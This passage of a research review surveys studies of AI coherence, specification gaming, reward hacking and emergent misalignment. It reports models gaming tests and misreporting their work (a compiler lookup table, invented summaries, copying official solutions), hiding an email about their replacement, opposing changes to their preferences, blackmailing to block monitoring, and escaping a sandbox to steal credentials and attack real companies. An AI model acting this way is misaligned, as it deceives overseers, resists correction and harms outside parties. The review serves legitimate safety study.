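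Error-incoherence rose on every kind of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, separating those longer than the median for that question from the shorter ones. Errors were much less consistent in the longer attempts. The two groups were about equally accurate, so the effect of a high pass rate, as in model D, can't explain the difference.

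It is less clear that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. Uncertainty between several answers may make a model reason for longer, or a question may have only one answer that a short argument can support but several that a long one can. When the study's researchers instructed models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen.

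The effect of model size varied with question difficulty and model family. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as consistent or became slightly less so, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly on the hardest general knowledge questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The experiment comes close to testing whether networks acquire skill or the right goal first, but every training example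 headed for the correct target, so the networks had little opportunity to learn a wrong one.

Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of answers. This works for exam questions but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but they make an exception for flawed training objectives. They note that bias can arise because the model departs from its training objective or because the objective departs from what people wanted. They think their own tasks had no serious flaw in the objective, but they worry that where there is one, it will come to account for most of the error as models improve, because it will not shrink as the other errors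 do. A planner that maximised closed files perfectly would have no variance and would never depart from its objective, so all its remaining error would come from the managers' choice of what to count. The hospital would therefore still have this problem even if the industrial-accident prediction is right.

### Whether variance is incoherence

In ordinary speech, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or defeats its own purposes. An agent can vary its behaviour without doing either. A good poker player sometimes bluffs and sometimes folds with the same cards, choosing at random so that opponents can't predict which, and this is a coherent way to win money.

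The reverse is also possible. A strong hospital planner might toss a coin each month to pick its objective, maximising recoveries on heads and minimising them on tails. Its results would vary widely, yet in about half the months it would skilfully choose plan C. A system only has to stay consistent for as long as the harm takes, and the study compares separate attempts without measuring consistency within one. Variance between attempts does give some protection, since a change of objective could interrupt a harmful plan that takes longer than a month.

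Bias need not come from a wrong goal. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question is probably missing a fact. Exam questions can therefore show whether errors are consistent, but not whether consistent errors come from a goal. Questions about shutdown test for goals more directly. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample, which suggests that it had no settled preference, although the researchers chose that example for its unusually high variance.

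*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) adds that a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. For example, researchers have made models choose which country's citizens to save and treated the choices as preferences. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

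To avoid both problems, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or obviously desirable answers. They asked a model each question 20 times, and a second model sorted the answers into positions that no one could sincerely hold together. Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues also report that most conventional measures of consistency, applied to the raw data from the Hot Mess study, show consistency increasing with model size. The claim that larger models are less coherent therefore depends heavily on the choice of measure.

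The new test is deliberately lenient, and Graham and colleagues don't claim it proves that leading models are coherent. It also uses short questions and no tools, whereas Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding concerned long chains of reasoning and action. A model could give the same sensible answer 20 times to a question about a medical emergency and still act incoherently during a week-long software project.

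Some models did very badly on the forgiving test. Researchers often train an ordinary model further on one bad habit and study the result as a stand-in for an AI with harmful goals. After such training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave five incompatible accounts of its identity in 20 attempts. Another version, trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked about their own identity as when they asked about the model's. A harmful answer from one of these models is therefore weak evidence of a lasting harmful goal. The training may also have damaged the models more generally, since two of the least coherent had lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test.

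Some variation in a system's behaviour makes no difference to whether it reaches its goal. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave agents identical tasks repeatedly and scored how closely the attempts matched. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they used and in what order, scoring 0.87 on average, but less consistent in the inputs they gave those tools, scoring 0.69. They succeeded 90 percent of the time where the order of tools was consistent, compared with 61 percent where it wasn't. Variation in the inputs had no significant relation to success.

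### Gaming the specification

The Hot Mess study did not examine what happens when the stated objective is flawed. A system may then score well in a way the objective's writers did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a language model could do this.

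| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Sending the rating link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a replacement for the assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Easy programming | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong result |
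| Hard programming | The same, with harder problems |
| Quiz | Giving a wrong answer that the prompt says will score highly |
| Choice of action | Choosing a bad action that the prompt says will earn a high reward |

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. In one data-entry run, Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing. It read the program that would score its work, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary.

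Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then tested whether training had made gaming more common. Developers produce reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when, for example, it solves a mathematics problem or its code passes a test. They compared four open models with versions that developers had trained further in this way. The later version in every pair gamed more often, by 32 to 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a 50 percent rise would take a model from gaming 20 times in 100 to 30. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of models with this training.

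Gaming increased by an average of 301 percent in the three programming settings and 43 percent in the other five. The researchers suggest that this may be because much of the training consists of programming problems. Models may have learned to game tests during training, or they may have learned a style of reasoning that leads to gaming later. Outsiders can't tell which because they can't see the training.

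Because each pair shares a starting point, the comparison is better evidence about training than a ranking of unrelated models. But it doesn't isolate a change in the models' goals. Some of the earlier versions made too little progress in the more complicated settings to have a chance to cheat, so greater ability explains part of the increase. Giving models more time to reason had only a weak effect. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error.

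Some settings give clearer evidence of a wrong goal than others. A model that hides an unwelcome email is acting against its user, but one that gives the quiz answer the prompt says will score highest may be trying to do what the user wants. Explicitly telling models not to use the relevant trick reduced gaming in every model except Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. The instruction almost eliminated gaming in the sales setting but worked less well in the programming settings. A model determined to maximise its score by any means would not stop because of one sentence in the instructions, so many of these cases look more like poor judgement about what the user wanted than pursuit of the score for its own sake. In real use, people can't forbid every trick, because they don't know them all.

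### When code passes the tests but doesn't work

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the reverse in *SpecBench*, where stronger models did better. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a data-reading program of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see and run tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

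Nearly all the agents did almost perfectly on the visible tests. Models with higher scores on the MMLU general knowledge test had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores, because they passed more of the hidden tests, but even the strongest had some gap. Gaps were larger on longer tasks. The 90th-percentile gap, which describes the worst cases, grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size, though code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

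The most blatant case involved a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent used an existing compiler to work out the correct output for every visible test program, then stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the agent's attempts discarded the real compiler because the lookup table scored higher. Together, the model and the search program therefore acted as an optimiser for visible tests, whether or not the model had a lasting goal of passing them.

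Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, agents built features that worked separately but not together. One database could join two tables, group records and filter the groups, but it failed when a single query required all three. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say the gap between the two scores was not deliberate.

The gap therefore measures gaming and incompetence together. Zhao and colleagues partly separated them by showing the agents tests that combined features. If an agent lacked only the incentive to do the work, this should have closed the gap. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which fits that explanation. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points as the agent struggled with the extra demands, and on several others it barely changed. These results suggest that the agents couldn't do the work.

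Once the gap is understood this way, the two studies are compatible. Suppose a weak agent writes ten databases. Eight have a gap of 60 points because their features don't work together, the other two have no gap, and none is a cheat. A stronger agent also writes ten. Two have the same fault and the same gap, one is a cheat that uses a lookup table and has a gap of 100 points, and the rest have no gap. The average gap falls from 48 points to 22, although cheating has risen from none to one in ten. The studies also compare different things. Zhao and colleagues ranked different models by general knowledge, while Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after a particular kind of training. Greater ability can improve honest work even as training on scores makes cheating more common.

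### Results for newer models

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five sets of tests. Unlike the SpecBench gap, their analysis separated passes that a model hadn't earned from passes it had gained by deliberate exploitation. To count as deliberate, an attempt had to show a specific trick, evidence that the model had knowingly chosen it, and a connection between the trick and the score. The table shows the share of passed tasks that involved deliberate exploitation on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks.

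| Developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | Latest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Models often cheated by searching the project's stored history for the official solution. The rise in cheating fits the view that more capable models find more ways to exploit a flawed score, but the rate fell sharply in still more capable models, so it doesn't have to keep rising. Part of the fall may not be real, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task, and failed tasks aren't counted. Luo and colleagues checked this for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four, so most of the improvement was real. But they did not give the models equal access to the internet or to project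 histories. On Terminal-Bench, another set of tests, Fable 5.1 had a slightly higher cheating rate than Fable 5, at 3 percent against 1.5 percent.

Other recent results also depend heavily on the tasks. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, found no gaming in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and attributes this partly to prompts and tasks designed to prevent gaming. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus and Sonnet models reached answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and that a GPT Sol model did so in half of its runs. In most of these cases, the model made up a value that happened to match the correct one.

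Even a single model can look honest in one test and not in another. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem that users had reported in earlier ones. But Luo and colleagues cite an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, which found that the same model had looked up the solution in the original project in 57 percent of 731 runs. An agent that pursued high scores above all would presumably cheat wherever it could. These models seem to cheat only in some circumstances. Difficulty may be a factor, since *Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to attempt to cheat on harder tasks.

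### How far to trust such tests

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 earlier studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. No study did well on the last criterion. The researchers call the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the direction and quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

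Two of the studies concerned reward hacking. One found it in reasoning models. The other trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, after which they rewrote their own reward function less than 1 percent of the time. Further training against gaming didn't eliminate this behaviour. The review calls this evidence weakly plausible too, though it says a stricter judge might call it speculative.

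The evidence for goal misgeneralisation came from a single study of models trained on insecure code, and Uuk and colleagues say the models' behaviour may have been random or inconsistent. Graham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when their insecure-code model gave five accounts of itself. The game-playing agents are much clearer examples because researchers could move the coin and watch where the agent went.

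The review's standards also apply to the 2026 experiments, which came after its August 2025 cutoff. The Hot Mess study and SpecBench do worst on whether they measure what they claim to, because they rely on imperfect proxies, variance for incoherence and a gap for gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measure gaming more directly, but in small invented situations. A few models' outputs mentioned that the situation might be a test, and models may behave better or worse in such cases than in real use. Luo and colleagues used established benchmarks that were not designed to tempt models into cheating, which makes their results more realistic, although the tasks were still tests.

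None of these experiments follows a system for months while it has real power and a reason to resist correction, which is the situation in the argument from neutrality to danger. Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically. Researchers can let a model cheat on a programming task, but not try to seize a company's servers to see whether it persists.

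## Whether a language model's values can be set independently of its abilities

Engineers could switch the hospital planner from closed files to recoveries by changing one column of a table, but a language model has no such column. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Knowing chemistry helps the model predict how a chemistry lecture continues, and knowing what people resent and forgive helps it predict how an apology continues. It therefore acquires abilities and a detailed picture of human values from the same text.

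Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Both methods can change ability and conduct together. For example, rewarding a model for code that passes its tests makes it better at programming, but may also teach it to cheat.

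The practical reading of the neutrality claim is that developers should be able to change a model's values without much effect on its abilities, and vice versa. "Values" here means patterns in what a model chooses or does, whether or not it cares about anything. The most direct evidence would be two models that share a starting point and have the same measured ability but very different measured values. Critics who think beliefs and values are entangled would expect such pairs to be rare. Even a perfect pair would show only that developers could instil those particular values, not that all values are equally easy to instil.

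### Preferences in larger models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The models had to answer A or B, and saw each pair in both orders. Because their answers varied, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and modelled the choices like this:

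P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap in utility into a probability. If x's average utility is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest ones had circular preferences in less than 1 percent of the triples tested, and the values they gave gambles were closer to the average value of the prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. These models come closer to the pattern that von Neumann and Morgenstern described, but the murderous doctor fits that pattern equally well.

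Convergence matters more for the neutrality claim, because models that scored higher on the MMLU general knowledge test also had more similar utilities. This might suggest that ability brings particular values with it. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is overlapping pretraining data. This is plausible, since models that learn more from the same texts could both score higher and pick up more of the values in them. Another possible cause is that developers tend to train their assistants to behave in similar ways. Separating these explanations would require training very able models on quite different texts.

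Only some of the values that larger models shared were reassuring. Larger models were more opposed than smaller ones to gaining power by coercion, but also to having their own preferences changed, as Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi and the pill would predict. These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the researchers don't claim that the models resist retraining. GPT-4o's answers also implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but this kind of preference disappeared when it could choose a neutral option.

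To change a model's preferences, the researchers then simulated an assembly of citizens with profiles based on US census data, and fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to match the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the majority on test questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. It chose its own highest-utility option 30.0 percent of the time, down from 36.6. So developers can change a model's preferences without changing its size. But this model already agreed with the assembly on most questions, and the experiment doesn't show how easily it could have acquired preferences that hardly anyone has written down.

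### When one bad habit brings others

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues produced a much bigger change, though with a narrower lesson, by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code containing security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, and in 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when Betley's team presented nearly identical code as material for a security course, which removed the implication that its author meant harm.

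Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It would be weak evidence about values if the training had simply damaged the model, so Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured ability as well as conduct in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 harmful datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

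They measured each change in misbehaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that misbehaved 20 percent of the time before training and 60 percent afterwards would have a shift of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Ability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following.

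| Model | Misbehaviour shift | Change in ability (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

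Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability, and four of those six misbehaved much more. This is close to the ideal comparison, because each model differs from its original only in the extra training. But Qwen3-8B gave far fewer coherent answers (last column) despite doing slightly better on the ability tests, so it became less useful in a way those tests missed. The researchers also scored misbehaviour only in the coherent answers, which may not be typical of the rest.

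Gemma-4-31B may be the cleanest case. Its ability and coherence barely changed and most kinds of misbehaviour hardly increased, but deception shifted by 0.425. A rise from 60 to 77 percent of tests, for example, would give the same shift. Other language models judged the answers, and each model had only one training run per dataset, so the exact figures could easily change.

The shift had no clear relation to model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama changed more than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues think Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because their training method left part of its unusual design untouched. Such a low score doesn't show that a model's good values are secure.

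These experiments show that a model's values are connected to one another, which is different from being connected to its ability. A developer who wants a model that writes insecure code for security tests but is otherwise honest may find that simple fine-tuning makes its character worse in general. That makes it harder to set one value at a time, even if the model's ability stays the same.

Different kinds of misbehaviour are fairly loosely connected, so training doesn't simply make a model better or worse in every respect at once. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on Betley's eight questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions on average, yet their discrimination shift was 0.18.

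### Why the habit spreads

One explanation is that to predict text well in pretraining, a model needs some way to represent different kinds of author, because the next words depend on who is writing. Examples of bad advice are evidence of a reckless author, so fine-tuning on them may strengthen the model's representation of such an author. If the model uses that representation on every subject, its answers will get worse on all of them.

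Nadaf tested this idea in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in its internal activity pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout a fine-tuning run reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding them to a model without harmful fine-tuning made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned.

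This is good evidence that the route along which bad habits spread existed before the harmful training. But Nadaf started from a model that its developer had already trained as an assistant, so pretraining may not be the only source. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that pretraining plays a role. They used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards, and this also worked with a version that had only been pretrained. Blocking the directions in Nadaf's experiment also removed the narrow bad habit, so it did not produce a model with the habit and an otherwise good character.

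Other results suggest that the effect is fragile. In Nadaf's own tests, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 percent for those trained on the same code with an educational purpose. Betley's control therefore did not make the expected difference in this model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but that this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. After correcting for length, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. It is hard to say whether such training changes something deep in the model or only the style of answer it currently tends to give.

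### From cheating to wider misconduct

The insecure-code experiments gave models deliberately harmful examples. Later in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that misbehaviour also spread from reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that learned to cheat later pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious goals and sabotaged work. An inoculation prompt, which told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, prevented most of the spread, although the model still cheated.

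*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated both results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers altered the tests for 103 programming problems to expect wrong answers, so that an honest solution would fail. They then checked how the trained models behaved in other situations, for example whether they would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat did much worse on these checks than models that hadn't. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also learned to cheat, but did about as well on the checks as models that never had.

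Both groups in the comparison learned the same way to cheat but developed different values. One sentence in the prompt about what cheating meant was enough to separate the skill from the values. Such prompts may not always work, since Jose and Stastny cite another replication, on different models, that found no measurable benefit from them.

They also tried to prevent this misalignment in advance by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended this view when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without the documents. When the documents instead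 linked cheating to particular ethical opinions previously unrelated to it, models that learned to cheat adopted those opinions. In this setting, at least, adding a connection was easier than breaking one the model already had. A model's account of its values was also a poor guide to how later training would change them.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the trained model escaped from its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside companies to get an answer key, even after noting that the targets were real. The version they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

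When there was no obvious grader to satisfy, the trained model seemed well behaved, and the researchers found no sign that its goals included preserving itself or sabotaging research. The change was narrower than in MacDiarmid's study and looks more like the pursuit of high scores than a generally malicious character. The study doesn't hold ability constant, since so much reinforcement learning may well have changed the model's abilities too.

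The experiment also shows that measurements of a model's values can be unreliable, since ordinary alignment tests detected little wrong with this model. Anthropic also admits that its checks before release did not detect the severe misalignment behind real cybersecurity incidents. Two models with the same test results may therefore have very different values, which weakens both the evidence for convergence and the evidence that a particular model is safe.

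### What developers report about ability and alignment

Developers' own comparisons show ability and alignment moving together in some cases and diverging in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced the model of that name as the smartest and best aligned in the world. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that Astra resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It partly credits new safety training, so the improvement did not come from greater ability alone.

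OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns that arose in testing, according to a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

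This is a counterexample to the idea that alignment improves automatically with ability, and it comes from a company with strong commercial reasons to release the model. The two versions may have differed in many parts of their training, so this example doesn't show that ability caused the decline.

### How human-like safe motivations need to be

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think that developers using current methods will not be able to give a powerful AI the values they intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training selects whatever drives happen to produce rewarded behaviour, and that these will probably be complicated, strange and inhuman. The drives may look harmless in training, but in a far more powerful system, or in circumstances unlike its training, they would lead to a future that contains almost nothing people value.

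In an essay on the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions how alien these drives will be. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants but could not make them care about genetic fitness, because nobody had that concept until recently. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness very early, so training can use those concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a model can understand honesty without being motivated by it, but he thinks having the concept makes the motivation more likely, and that the success of quite basic training methods supports this. Anyone who counts a chatbot's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should also count good behaviour in such situations as evidence that alignment is easier.

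Carlsmith still thinks that the motivations of future systems may be quite strange, and his main reply allows for that. He grants that a long-term goal that is even slightly wrong could be disastrous if an AI optimised the whole future for it, but he thinks developers should aim for something less ambitious, an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI needs to refuse certain actions, such as deceiving its users or resisting shutdown, but it need not want exactly the future that people want. An image classifier can recognise cats reliably enough for practical use even if it makes some mistakes no person would. Similarly, an AI's reasons for refusing could be odd as long as it refuses in the dangerous situations that actually arise.

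This reply greatly reduces how much developers have to get right, but Carlsmith points out several of its limits. An AI with even some long-term ambitions might look for the nearest harmful plan that its prohibitions don't cover. It might also fake good behaviour during testing. Strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems more intelligent than people, and hopes to use earlier, safer systems to find something better.

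Carlsmith also observes that misbehaving models have mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, such as completing a task, rather than alien ones. The model that Qi and colleagues trained pursued a recognisable goal, high scores, but this did not make it safe. It attacked outside companies even though it had identified them as real and as targets that its instructions ruled out. Carlsmith's plan depends on models refusing such actions, and a common training method had removed that refusal in situations where a high score was at stake.
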